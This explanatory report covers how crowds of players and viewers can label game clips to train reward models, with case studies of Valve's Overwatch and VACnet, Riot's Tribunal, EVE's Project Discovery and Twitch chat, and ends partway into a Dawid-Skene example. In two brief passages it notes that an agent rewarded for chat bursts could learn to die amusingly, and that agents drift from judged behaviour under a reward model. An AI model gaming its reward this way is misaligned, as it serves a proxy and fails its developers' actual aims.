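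Viewers of the same stream can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They share one camera view, so a rock that hides the pet's feet hides them from everyone. They hear the same commentator, who may shout "What a jump!" before anyone has voted. If the stream shows a running tally, they also see how earlier viewers voted.

Adding more viewers hardly helps. At $r = 0.05$, the first 100 viewers are worth about 17 independent judges, and no crowd of any size is worth more than 20. If the developer can halve the correlation, the same 1,000 viewers are worth about 38. A second camera angle or a few seconds of silence from the commentator might help. The running tally is probably the easiest of these causes to remove, and researchers have tested the effect of earlier votes in large experiments.

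### The effect of a planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. They planted an upvote on some comments and a downvote on others, and left the rest alone for comparison. MIT News reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone. If 50 in 1,000 readers would normally have upvoted it, 66 would now. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also led other readers to upvote the comment to correct them, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

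Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that changed opinions were a significant part of the planted votes' effect. The votes could also have attracted more generous readers, which the researchers could check because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little evidence that different kinds of people had turned up to vote, but they did find that groups of users changed how often they voted up.

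It can be sensible for a voter to follow earlier votes. In *Social influence bias and the karma system*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about the experiment, one reader considers an otherwise good post whose mathematics he can't fully follow. He would probably upvote it if its three existing votes were all positive, but not if they were all negative, because the mathematics would then probably contain an error. A novice watching a strategy game might reason the same way. But such a vote mostly repeats the earlier ones, so a developer who counts it as a fourth independent opinion will be too confident in the result.

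The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, planted random votes on Reddit, another site where users vote on posts and comments, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, but there was no such herding for upvoted comments. A downvote lowered the final score of a post by 5% and that of a comment by 37%, so readers there did not reliably correct unfair negative votes. Reddit shows high-scoring items more prominently, so a planted vote could change how many people saw an item as well as what they thought of it.

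Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the category the site called "fun". A game stream may be closer to "fun" than to politics, so a visible tally might not inflate scores by 25%. A developer could easily test this by showing the tally to a random half of the viewers.

### Hiding the tally without hiding the result

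Even so, a developer who hides the tally until the vote closes loses little accuracy and may gain some. Glenski and Weninger describe a study by Wu and Huberman that compared two online platforms. Opinions followed regular patterns when users could not see earlier ratings, but tended to end up either neutral or polarised when they could. If people vote in an open chat, as they did on Twitch Plays Robotics, they can read one another's votes even when the tally is hidden, which a private voting button would prevent.

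Hiding the running tally may discourage voting, because people want to see that their vote counts. Cobot's designers expected users who saw no effect to lose interest, and a running tally is the simplest way to show an effect. Neither experiment with planted votes tested hidden tallies, so they don't show how many votes a developer would lose by hiding the tally.

A reasonable compromise is to acknowledge each press at once without showing anyone else's, and to publish the result when voting ends. On a delayed stream, the vote has to stay open until the viewers furthest behind have had time to answer. Later, the game can show players how the pet has changed since they voted. People can still learn what the crowd tends to like, which may influence their next vote, but the first few presses don't sway everyone else's judgement of the same clip.

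### Paid raters against experts, task by task

The jury theorem gives the number of votes needed only if the developer already knows how reliable the judges are. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, measured the number directly for paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They chose five language tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten independent answers for each item.

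In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated how strongly each expressed six emotions and how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had rated the same headlines. The researchers measured how closely one expert's ratings matched the average of the others, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. They then looked for the smallest group of workers whose average rating matched the experts at least as well.

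| Rating | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative overall | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | not reached with 10 |

The average over all seven ratings was four workers per expert. A developer who used that figure for every rating would collect twice as many votes as needed for anger and fewer than half the votes needed for surprise. All seven ratings used the same headlines and the same experts, so even a small change in the question can greatly change the number of votes needed.

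The other four tasks gave similarly mixed results:

- When workers rated how similar two words were in meaning, the average of ten workers had a correlation of 0.952 with the reference scores. An earlier study with ten people had reached 0.958.
- When workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, a majority of ten was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such items, so the workers came close but did not catch up.
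- When workers decided which of two events in a text happened first, a majority of ten was right 94% of the time. There was no expert figure for this simplified version of the task.
- When workers chose which of three meanings "president" had in a passage, the majority disagreed with the expert label only once in 177 passages. Nine of the ten workers had rejected that label, and it turned out to be a mistake.

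Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better, on average, than one trained on a single expert's ratings. The researchers suggest this is because every judge, expert or not, has personal habits. A program trained on one expert's ratings learns that expert's habits, but when many workers each rate a few headlines, their habits partly cancel out. This is weak evidence, because the programs predicted poorly in every case and had only 100 headlines to learn from, but it is still a reason for a studio not to have one designer label all its clips.

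These were paid raters reading short texts, and game clips can be much harder to judge. In Enduro, the majority vote of Brown and colleagues' six workers was right only 59% of the time. If the workers were equally reliable and made independent errors, each was right about 53% of the time. It would then take several hundred of them to match an expert who is right 90% of the time, and no number of workers would be enough if they were all only guessing.

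### Another vote or another clip?

A developer who can collect 1,000 votes could get ten on each of 100 clips or one on each of 1,000. Ten votes per clip make each label more accurate, but using 1,000 clips gives the reward model far more kinds of behaviour to learn from. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice by adding random errors to 12 standard data sets with known answers to simulate unreliable judges.

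In one test on a data set about mushrooms, the judges were right 60% of the time and the program had 100 examples. Collecting more votes on those examples improved the program more than labelling new ones once each. In another test, where the judges were right 80% of the time and the program had only 50 examples, labelling new ones worked better. More votes help when wrong labels limit the program, but they can't make up for the missing variety when it has seen too few examples.

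The cost of a new clip also matters. If preparing a clip costs three times as much as a vote, a clip with one vote costs 4 units and a clip with five votes costs 8. For the same money, the developer can have clips whose labels are right 60% of the time, or half as many clips whose labels are right 68% of the time. Sheng and colleagues found that five votes per example gave better results on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. With judges this unreliable, it also helped to keep the split between the votes instead of recording only the majority answer. For the pet's jump, that means storing seven yeses and three noes instead of a plain "yes".

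Games can usually produce clips easily, which is a reason to label new clips rather than collect more votes on old ones. But players need time to watch each clip, and clips of rare events, such as a rescue at the end of a long match, may be hard to obtain.

### Which clips need more votes

Developers can collect more votes on some clips than on others. Sheng and colleagues found that collecting more on the clips where people were most evenly split did worse in the long run than sharing votes out equally. This method wasted votes on a few clips that would always be split, and it never returned to clips that the first few judges had all got wrong.

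They had more success with a rule that estimates how likely the current majority is to be wrong. It starts by treating every possible share of yes votes as equally likely and updates this as votes come in. For a clip with two yeses and one no, the chance that the true majority is "no" is 31%. With seven yeses and three noes it is 11%, and with three yeses and no noes it is 6%. The next vote should therefore go to the clip at two to one. A clip with 600 yeses and 400 noes needs no more votes, even though people disagree about it a lot.

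They then combined this estimate with the trained program's uncertainty about each example. When judges were right 60% of the time, the program's average accuracy was 79.5% with the combined rule and 73.7% when every example received the same number of votes.

Stopping early also saves votes. If a developer plans to ask three people and the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a method that stops collecting labels for an image once an answer is likely enough to be correct. With simulated labellers, the method could label up to about 50% more images on the same budget.

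### Why a bigger budget can favour single votes

In simulations with a fixed cost per vote, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that repeated votes on the same example became less useful than votes on new examples as the budget grew. When workers were right 75% of the time, repeated votes gave better results until the budget reached about 60,000 votes, after which single votes on new examples were better. When workers were right 55% of the time, the change came at about 4,000 votes. With enough examples, the program could learn the correct pattern despite the random errors.

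Repeated votes also help more when the program being trained is flexible. Lin and colleagues give the example of a program that learns who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. If it can only choose a single cut-off age, it will put the cut-off near 65 even if many labels are wrong, whereas a more flexible program that can treat every age separately may learn each wrong label as a special case. A reward model built on a large neural network is also very flexible, which suggests collecting several votes per clip while the budget is small. However, Lin and colleagues tested simpler programs, and both their simulations and those of Sheng and colleagues assumed that judges make independent errors.

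Most recent work on comparisons comes from chatbot developers, who also use comparisons to train reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs improved the reward model steadily. This shows that a very large number of new pairs can be nearly worthless if their quality is poor, which one might not expect from the simulations with purely random errors. It doesn't show that a second vote on every pair would have been worthwhile, because the checking involved both people and AI systems.

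*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a much more expensive approach. Two paid annotators judge each item separately and must reach 90% agreement. When they differ, they discuss the case and settle it by written guidelines, not personal judgement. This suits a test set, where errors would distort every later measurement. It would be less suitable for a question such as "Is this pet good company?", because the discussion would remove differences in taste along with the mistakes.

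A developer can also mix cheap labels with expert ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with less accurate ones at 10 cents, on five tasks in which a model classified text. With $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and about $1,000 a mixture was best, and above that it was best to buy only accurate labels. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who had no expert to hire and compared different ways of using the same unreliable workers. The prices were arbitrary, so a studio would have to find its own thresholds.

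Research on crowds that train agents has not yet settled the question. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 voters, but every voter judged every pair of clips, so their results don't show whether some of those votes would have been more useful on new pairs.

On a live stream, shared errors are another reason to collect votes on new clips rather than more votes on the same one. If viewers' errors have a correlation of 0.05, 100 viewers judging one clip are worth about 17 independent judges. If the developer divides them into ten groups and shows each group a different clip, each group is worth about 7. Each label is less certain, but the developer gets ten labels instead of one from the same 100 votes.

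## Where have players' verdicts or viewers' reactions replaced expert labels?

Players of several large online games have judged recordings in far greater numbers than any crowd that trained an agent. Their verdicts trained classifiers, which are programs that sort recordings into categories such as "cheating" and "not cheating". Like a reward model, a classifier learns to predict what people would say about a piece of play, but no agent was trained on its predictions. These cases therefore show how well a crowd can supply labels and how well a model can learn from them, but not how an agent trained on those predictions would behave.

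### A jury of Counter-Strike players

In 2013 Valve, the developer of the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, introduced Overwatch, a system that let players judge whether other players had cheated. PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"* reported that certain experienced players could review reports of disruptive behaviour, watch replays and issue temporary bans. Valve called these players investigators and chose them by their wins, account age, hours of play, skill bracket and report count, according to PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike*.

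According to the Counter-Strike Wiki, when players reported someone, a Valve program collected the reports, chose one of the suspect's matches and sent the recording to a group of investigators. Each investigator watched eight rounds from the suspect's point of view. The recording skipped ahead whenever the suspect died. Valve replaced all names with generic ones and left out text and voice chat, so investigators couldn't recognise a friend or punish someone for being rude.

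Investigators then considered four charges: aim assistance, such as a program that aims the gun for the player; vision assistance, such as a "wallhack" that shows opponents through walls; other outside help; and griefing, which means deliberately spoiling the game for one's own team. For each charge, they chose between "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident Beyond a Reasonable Doubt".

This standard is sensible for bans, but it makes the verdicts awkward to use as training labels. An investigator who is 80% sure that a suspect cheated should still answer "Insufficient Evidence", as they should for a suspect who obviously played fair. A classifier trained on these verdicts receives the same label for both. The developer could recover some of the difference by keeping the vote counts, since investigators should disagree more on doubtful cases.

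### Innocent players as test cases

Valve checked investigators with gold questions, which are cases whose correct verdict is already known, including matches played by professionals from the teams NiP and Quantic. Professionals are a good choice because their aim and anticipation can look suspicious to a weaker player. According to PCGamesN, Valve said investigators correctly dismissed every test case.

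That result supports the claim that investigators rarely convicted honest players, but how strongly depends on the number of cases. If investigators convicted 5% of honest professionals, they would still dismiss 30 in a row about one time in five. The test also doesn't measure how often investigators missed cheaters, so a jury that dismissed everybody would pass it.

Investigators also received a score. According to Candid.Technology, the score rose when an investigator's verdict matched the majority and fell when it didn't, and investigators with high scores got more cases and more influence over the outcome. This saves Valve work, because nobody there has to know the right answer. However, an investigator who correctly spots a subtle cheat that everyone else misses loses points. From June 2015, investigators also earned experience points towards their profile rank, which gave them a modest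 reason to keep judging.

During the beta, investigators found evidence of disruptive behaviour in 90% of the cases with many reports, and the vast majority of their decisions were unanimous. These were probably the easiest cases, because Valve had selected suspects whom many players had already reported. By 2018 the conviction rate for cases that came from human reports was far lower.

### VACnet learns to predict the jury

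In a talk at the 2018 Game Developers Conference, Valve programmer John McDonald explained how the company had trained a classifier, VACnet, on Overwatch verdicts. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* gives a detailed account. VACnet analyses how people play and doesn't need to inspect their computers. The talk's abstract on GDC Vault, *Robocalypse Now*, presents this as a protection against attacks by cheaters.

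Valve started with aim assistance because it shows at a specific moment, when the player fires. For each shot, VACnet receives changes in the player's view direction from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it, along with the weapon, the distance and whether the shot missed, hit the body or hit the head. One extraordinary shot can be luck, so the model takes 140 shots from an eight-round stretch and estimates the probability that a human juror who saw them would convict the player.

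Players and VACnet both sent cases to Overwatch. Investigators convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases from players, depending on such things as school holidays and whether the game was on sale, and in 80% to 95% of the cases from VACnet.

The higher rate means VACnet wasted less of the investigators' time. It doesn't mean VACnet found 80% to 95% of cheaters, since the model could achieve a high rate by sending only the most blatant cases. McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheats remained difficult.

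VACnet had learned to predict investigators' verdicts, and a conviction is one of those verdicts. If investigators regularly mistook some honest but unusual way of aiming for an aimbot, VACnet would learn to report players who aimed that way, investigators would convict them, and the conviction rate would be high despite the mistake. Valve could discover the mistake only with evidence that didn't come from the investigators, such as recordings of players it knew to be honest.

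Valve wanted a model because there were so many matches to check. People played about 600,000 five-against-five matches a day, or six million individual performances. Checking all the players in one match took about four minutes of computing, so a day's matches needed 2.4 million minutes, or about 1,700 processors running around the clock. Valve bought twice that number to leave room for growth.

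### Keeping human reports in the loop

VACnet sent cases to a jury of player investigators, whose verdicts became new training data. If the investigators had judged only VACnet's suspects, they would mostly have seen the kinds of cheating it could already detect, and their verdicts would have given it few examples of new kinds.

Valve avoided this by keeping player reports. When a new cheat appeared, players could report it, investigators could convict, and VACnet could learn from the verdicts. This partly justified keeping human reports despite their low conviction rate. A studio that uses a model to choose clips for its players to judge should also include some clips that the model did not choose.

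After Valve retrained VACnet to detect a new cheat, nearly all of its cases might end in conviction until cheaters adapted. When Valve quietly introduced the system to the two-against-two mode, the conviction rate was 99% at first. It later fell because people had begun to play in ways that the old recordings did not contain, although the model was still as accurate on those recordings as before.

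This is the closest parallel in Overwatch to training an agent. An agent that practises against a reward model also moves away from the behaviour that people judged, though it doesn't intend to deceive. Christiano and colleagues needed fresh comparisons throughout training for the same reason. VACnet had an advantage because human judges reviewed every suspect it reported before a ban.

### What became of Overwatch

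According to the Counter-Strike Wiki, Valve removed Overwatch in an update on 22 March 2023 without mentioning it in the patch notes. GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?* reported that Overwatch returned on 25 April 2024 in Counter-Strike 2, the successor game. Investigators again watched recordings that typically lasted about ten minutes.

Valve also tested a newer version of the classifier, VACnet 3.0, on a limited set of matches and gave players an address to write to if they thought it had wrongly cancelled their match, according to patch notes on devtrackers.gg's *Counter-Strike 2*. By 2026 the game's ban messages had begun to name VACnet, as Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* noted.

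In August 2026 Valve gave a limited number of players a new version of Overwatch. Понікарчик (2026) reports in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* that these players' verdicts now serve as training data for VACnet and no longer directly affect the suspect.

The recordings are also shorter. Championat's *Valve запустила бета-версию нового «Патруля» в CS 2 на базе VACNet*, citing a person who examined the game's files, describes clips of 10 to 15 seconds in which the labeller can see players through walls. The labeller decides whether the player used aim assistance, a wallhack or a movement script, or was a bot that plays to collect rewards. According to PC Guru's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026), the system selects scenes that already look suspicious.

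A labeller could watch 40 to 60 such clips in the ten minutes that an old case took. Each label also refers to a particular moment, so the developer no longer has to guess which part of eight rounds convinced the jury. However, the labeller loses context. One movement may be enough to reveal an aimbot, but a player who seems to know what is behind a wall may have heard footsteps or made a lucky guess, and the labeller would have to watch several rounds to see whether the luck continued.

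Separating the label from the punishment should make the answers more useful for training, because people can answer without being sure enough to ban someone. They may also answer more carelessly, since their mistakes no longer visibly harm anyone. Valve has not yet published results showing which effect is larger.

### The Tribunal and a harder question

*League of Legends* sets two teams of five players, often strangers, against each other, and angry players may insult their teammates or get themselves killed on purpose. Riot Games, the game's developer, opened the Tribunal in May 2011 to let the community judge whether a player's behaviour deserved punishment. That question is less definite than whether someone used an aimbot, which has a true answer even if the jury can't find it.

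*STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes a two-stage process for judging players' behavior. First, players reported people they had just played with. If a player accumulated hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot put up to five of those matches into a case. In the second stage, reviewers saw the full chat, the scoreboard, the reports and any accompanying comments, and voted to punish or pardon the player.

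The second stage was necessary because losing players look for someone to blame. They could report a teammate as "unskilled", but they knew Riot didn't punish people for that, so some reported an offence that carried a penalty instead. A reviewer who saw five matches could better tell a weak player from one who kept dying deliberately.

Riot also tried to prevent careless votes. It limited how many cases a reviewer could see in a day, required a minimum time before each vote and let reviewers skip difficult cases. Later, reviewers could see the verdict and how strongly the others had agreed, and they had an accuracy score and a ranking. At first Riot also paid in-game currency, worth about two US cents by Blackburn and Kwak's calculation, for each vote that matched the majority.

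*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) reports 100 to 150 reviewers per Tribunal case, while Blackburn and Kwak estimate about 188 from Riot's public totals. Guilty players could be banned for a week, several months or longer, and suspensions resulting from Tribunal decisions damaged some professionals' careers.

### Where the jury and the staff disagreed

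A Riot employee said in 2013 that the Tribunal agreed with the company's staff on about 80% of cases, and that the staff were less lenient. With more than 100 votes per case, chance errors should rarely change a verdict unless the vote is close.

More votes therefore probably would not have removed most of the disagreement. The players may have applied a different standard from the staff, tolerating language that the staff did not. Reviewers may also have made the same mistakes about what they saw. Riot could treat its staff's verdicts as expert labels because it set the rules, but players have a reasonable claim to be the experts on what ruins a match for them.

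### Predicting the Tribunal's verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak tried to predict the verdicts from the information reviewers had seen. In April 2013 they collected 1,460,344 cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea, with almost 11 million reports. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on how the players had performed, who had reported whom, and what people had written in chat.

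They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen punished case a higher estimate of guilt than a randomly chosen pardoned one. A classifier that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They also tested how well the classifier could identify cases in which reviewers had overwhelmingly agreed to pardon or to punish.

| Information used | Punish or pardon, all cases | Overwhelming pardon | Overwhelming punishment |
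|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reports | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Chat | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The classifier was best at identifying players whom almost everyone wanted to pardon. It was worse at identifying those whom an overwhelming majority voted to punish, mainly because their cases looked much like those with a smaller but still strong majority for punishment. It often predicted a guilty verdict correctly but not the size of the majority.

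Agreement among reviewers also mattered in training. The classifier trained only on cases decided by overwhelming majorities did best on every test set, including cases that had divided the reviewers. One trained on strong majorities did nearly as well, while one trained on narrow majorities did considerably worse. The classifier apparently learned from clear cases what toxic behaviour looks like and could apply this to less clear ones.

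A studio with many clips could copy this by training first on those where most voters agreed. On questions of taste, though, leaving out clips with evenly split votes, such as those of a lively pet, removes the evidence that players want different things.

Blackburn and Kwak write in their summary that the model discriminates between guilty and innocent behaviour "about 80% of the time". That figure is the AUC, not the share of verdicts the classifier got right. They compare it with the Tribunal's 80% agreement with Riot's staff and suggest that the classifier could replace the crowd with no real loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't support that, because the two figures measure different things against different standards.

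Even if the classifier had matched the Tribunal on 80% of cases, it would probably have matched the staff less often. If the Tribunal agreed with the staff on 80% of cases, and the classifier's disagreements with the Tribunal were independent of the Tribunal's disagreements with the staff, the classifier would agree with the staff on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ of cases. The second term covers the cases in which the two disagreements cancel out. The same loss of agreement can occur when a reward model predicts players' votes and the votes only approximate what the developer wants.

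Their more modest proposal, to have the classifier handle clear cases and leave borderline ones to people, is sounder. Finding clear pardons is particularly valuable because a wrongly punished player may leave the game, while a wrongly pardoned one who misbehaves again will return to the Tribunal.

### What the reviewers may have relied on

Blackburn and Kwak found that the most informative single feature was the tone of the accused player's messages. They measured it by looking up words in a list that rates how pleasant each word is from 1 to 9. Punished players averaged 5.725 and pardoned players 5.779. Such a small difference can help a classifier over many cases, but by itself it would be a poor reason to punish anybody.

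The number of reports from teammates ranked second, and the number of comments attached to those reports was also in the top five. Blackburn and Kwak take more reports in one match as a sign of worse behaviour, which is plausible. But reviewers could see the reports before they voted, so some may have followed the accusers, much as planted votes on the news site influenced later ones. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but Riot could have tested them by hiding the reports from a random half of the reviewers.

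Blackburn and Kwak also tested the classifier on Western European cases after training it on North American ones. It predicted ordinary verdicts less well than it had in North America, but predicted overwhelming pardons equally well. Players in the two regions apparently agreed more about obvious innocence than about where punishable behaviour begins. A reward model trained on one country's players will probably transfer best on clear cases, so developers should collect local votes on the rest.

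### Project Discovery

Players of the space game *EVE Online* took on a task unrelated to their skill at the game, whereas in the cheating and toxicity cases players judged other players in a game they knew well. In Project Discovery, a small game inside *EVE Online*, they looked at microscope images of human cells and chose the parts of the cell where a protein appeared. The images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a scientific project that maps where proteins are found.

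*Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science to improve large-scale image classification* (Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues, 2018) reports that 322,006 players made nearly 33 million classifications in a year, or about 100 each. The players did more than reproduce the experts' labels, as they also identified patterns that the Atlas had not annotated. Experts who label from a fixed list can miss a category, and collecting more of their labels won't reveal it.

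The researchers separately trained a neural network to recognise 29 patterns and combined it with the players' annotations. The combined system reached an F1 score of 0.72, a measure that balances the share of the system's labels that are correct against the share of the correct labels that it finds. A system with 72% on both would score 0.72. The researchers concluded that the players' data improved on what deep learning could do with the existing annotations.

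*Analysis of the Human Protein Atlas Image Classification competition* described a public contest for the same kind of task in 2019, and the winning networks clearly beat the 2018 system. The earlier score is therefore a poor guide to how much a crowd would add to a current network. Game developers can still use the format, because hundreds of thousands of people will label images inside a game even when the images have nothing to do with it.

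### Chat as a sign that something happened

Stream viewers also react without being asked, by typing messages and sending emotes, the small pictures that stand for laughter, surprise or mockery on Twitch. The developer gets enormous numbers of these reactions for free, but nobody has told the viewers what to judge.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Video Highlight Prediction Using Audience Chat Reactions*, used chat to find the highlights of professional League of Legends matches. They trained models on the video and on viewers' messages in English and traditional Chinese. The labels, however, came from existing highlight videos, so the people who edited those videos determined what counted as a highlight. The results showed that viewers' messages contain useful information about which moments are worth watching again.

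A moment can be worth rewatching because somebody played badly. Viewers may fill the chat after a brilliant escape or a ridiculous death, and the number of messages doesn't show which one happened. If a developer rewarded an agent for bursts of chat, the agent could learn to die in ways that amuse viewers.

In *Moment-to-moment Engagement Prediction through the Eyes of the Observer*, Melhart, Gravina and Yannakakis (2020) trained small neural networks to use 40 features of the play to predict how busy a streamer's chat would be. Their data covered several hundred matches of the shooter *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* from five popular streamers, with more than 100,000 in-game events. The best models averaged about 80% accuracy, and the best single result was 84%. The models worked about as well on streamers they had not been trained on.

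This is good evidence that events in the game affect how much viewers write. The researchers use this activity to measure the audience's engagement, which is reasonable if it isn't taken as a sign of approval. It may miss some of the audience's interest, since viewers can be too absorbed in a tense moment to type.

Emotes can help separate approval from ridicule. In *Emote-Controlled* (2020), Kobs and colleagues used emotes to help estimate whether Twitch comments are positive or negative. Ordinary sentiment tools don't cover emotes, so they miss much of what viewers express. But an emote's meaning depends on the channel and the joke. Viewers use "Kappa", a grinning face, to mark sarcasm, so "great jump" followed by Kappa probably means the opposite.

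Even when an emote is interpreted correctly, the viewer may be reacting to the streamer's remark, another viewer or the music rather than the game. The stream's delay makes it harder to tell, because viewers don't tag their laughter the way viewers of Twitch Plays Robotics tagged their votes with a colour.

Busy channels also need a different threshold from quiet ones. Fifty messages in ten seconds may be unusually many for a channel that usually gets five, but few for one that usually gets 200. A developer could divide the message count by the channel's recent average, look for moments that stand out, and move the window back to allow for the delay. This would produce a list of moments that probably contain something remarkable.

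That list is more useful for choosing clips than for labelling them. The developer can show players the chosen clips, along with some that drew no reaction, and ask a specific question, such as which of two rescues was better. Without the clips that drew no reaction, players would see only the agent's most dramatic moments and not its ordinary competence, which viewers rarely have reason to mention.

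## How should judgements be weighted by the reliability of the judge?

A simple vote count gives every player's judgement equal weight. If one of ten players is right 90% of the time and the others are right only slightly more than half the time, the developer should give that player's vote more weight. The right weight is easy to calculate when the judges' errors are independent and the developer knows how reliable each judge is. Estimating reliability is much harder, because most viewers cast only a few votes.

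### Log-odds weights

Suppose that a clip is equally likely to show a real jump or a failed one. A judge with reliability $p$ says "yes" to a real jump with probability $p$ and to a failed one with probability $1-p$. A "yes" from this judge therefore multiplies the odds of a real jump by $p/(1-p)$, and a "no" divides them by the same number. If the judges' errors are independent, the developer can multiply the factors for all the votes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

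$$\log\frac{P(\text{jump})}{P(\text{no jump})} = \sum_i v_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is +1 if judge $i$ said "yes" and −1 if they said "no". If a judge is right with probability $p$, the best weight for their vote is thus the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The single-trainer Advise rule is the special case in which every judge has the same reliability $C$.

With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five 60% judges have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% judge outvotes them. If that judge says "yes" and the other five say "no", the probability of a real jump is 54%. A sixth 60% judge saying "no" would reverse the result.

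A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so the developer should treat a "yes" from this judge as a "no" from someone who is right 70% of the time.

If real jumps are rare, the sum has to start below zero. When one attempt in five is a real jump, the sum starts at $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39, and a single "yes" from a judge who is right 60% of the time is far from enough to make a jump the more likely answer.

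### The voter who always says no

A single reliability score can be high even when a judge's habits make their answers useless. Ipeirotis (2011) gives the example of a worker who sorted websites into two categories, G and X, and answered G for 99.9% of the G sites and 99.2% of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, this worker would be right 90% of the time and get a weight of 2.20, even though their answer of G gives almost no information about the site.

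A viewer of the robot stream who pressed "no" every time without looking would also have appeared fairly reliable, since most of the judged attempts at "jump" received only "no" votes.

The remedy is to measure both the share of real jumps that each judge accepts, $\psi$, and the share of failures that the judge rejects, $\eta$. A "yes" then adds $\log(\psi/(1-\eta))$ to the sum, and a "no" subtracts $\log(\eta/(1-\psi))$. For Ipeirotis's worker, the common answer "G" adds 0.008 in favour of G. The rare answer "X" adds 2.77 in favour of X, because the worker gave it 16 times as often for X sites as for G sites. But the developer must now estimate two numbers for each judge from the same few votes.

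### Measuring judges with gold questions

The direct way to estimate reliability is to include gold questions among the ordinary ones and count how many the judge gets right. Valve did this in Overwatch with matches played by professionals. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels the person gives. Someone who labels 400 clips should therefore see about 20 gold questions.

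In the first run of the robot stream, the average voter cast 18 votes, which allows about four gold questions under this rule. A viewer who gets three of the four right has an estimated accuracy of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%, so the viewer could be excellent or worse than a coin toss.

The estimate would still be imprecise if all 18 clips had known answers. With 12 right out of 18, the interval runs from 44% to 84%, and the weight from −0.25 to 1.64. The developer would also have learned nothing from this viewer about any new clip. Each gold question improves the measurement of the judge but uses up an answer that could have gone to an unlabelled item. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off for numerical estimates such as prices.

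A developer needs about 92 gold questions to measure the accuracy of a judge who is right 60% of the time to within ten percentage points. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) similarly recommends between a few tens and a hundred, but its advice is for companies that pay annotators according to their results. Few players would tolerate a test that long.

The same paper recommends that gold questions have answers that are certain and resemble the ordinary questions in format and difficulty. These aims conflict when the ordinary clips are hard to judge, because clips with obvious answers mostly test whether someone can judge obvious clips.

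A small set of gold questions also becomes a less reliable test once workers recognise them. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can jointly identify the few gold questions in a large batch and take extra care over them. Viewers who share a chat could do this within minutes. The survey also mentions collecting the votes first and having an expert check a selection afterwards, which leaves no gold questions for the crowd to recognise.

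### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' error rates without any known answers. They were considering patient records, where an observer's entry may be wrong and the patient's true response is unavailable. The problem is difficult because the developer needs the right answers to measure the judges' reliability, but has to infer those answers from the same judges.

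Their method, as Ipeirotis describes it, starts with the majority's labels and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then weights the votes by those error rates to produce better labels, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

Suppose that five players judge whether a pet jumped in each of six clips:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Clip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
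| Dina | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Emil | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fay | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Gus | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hal | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

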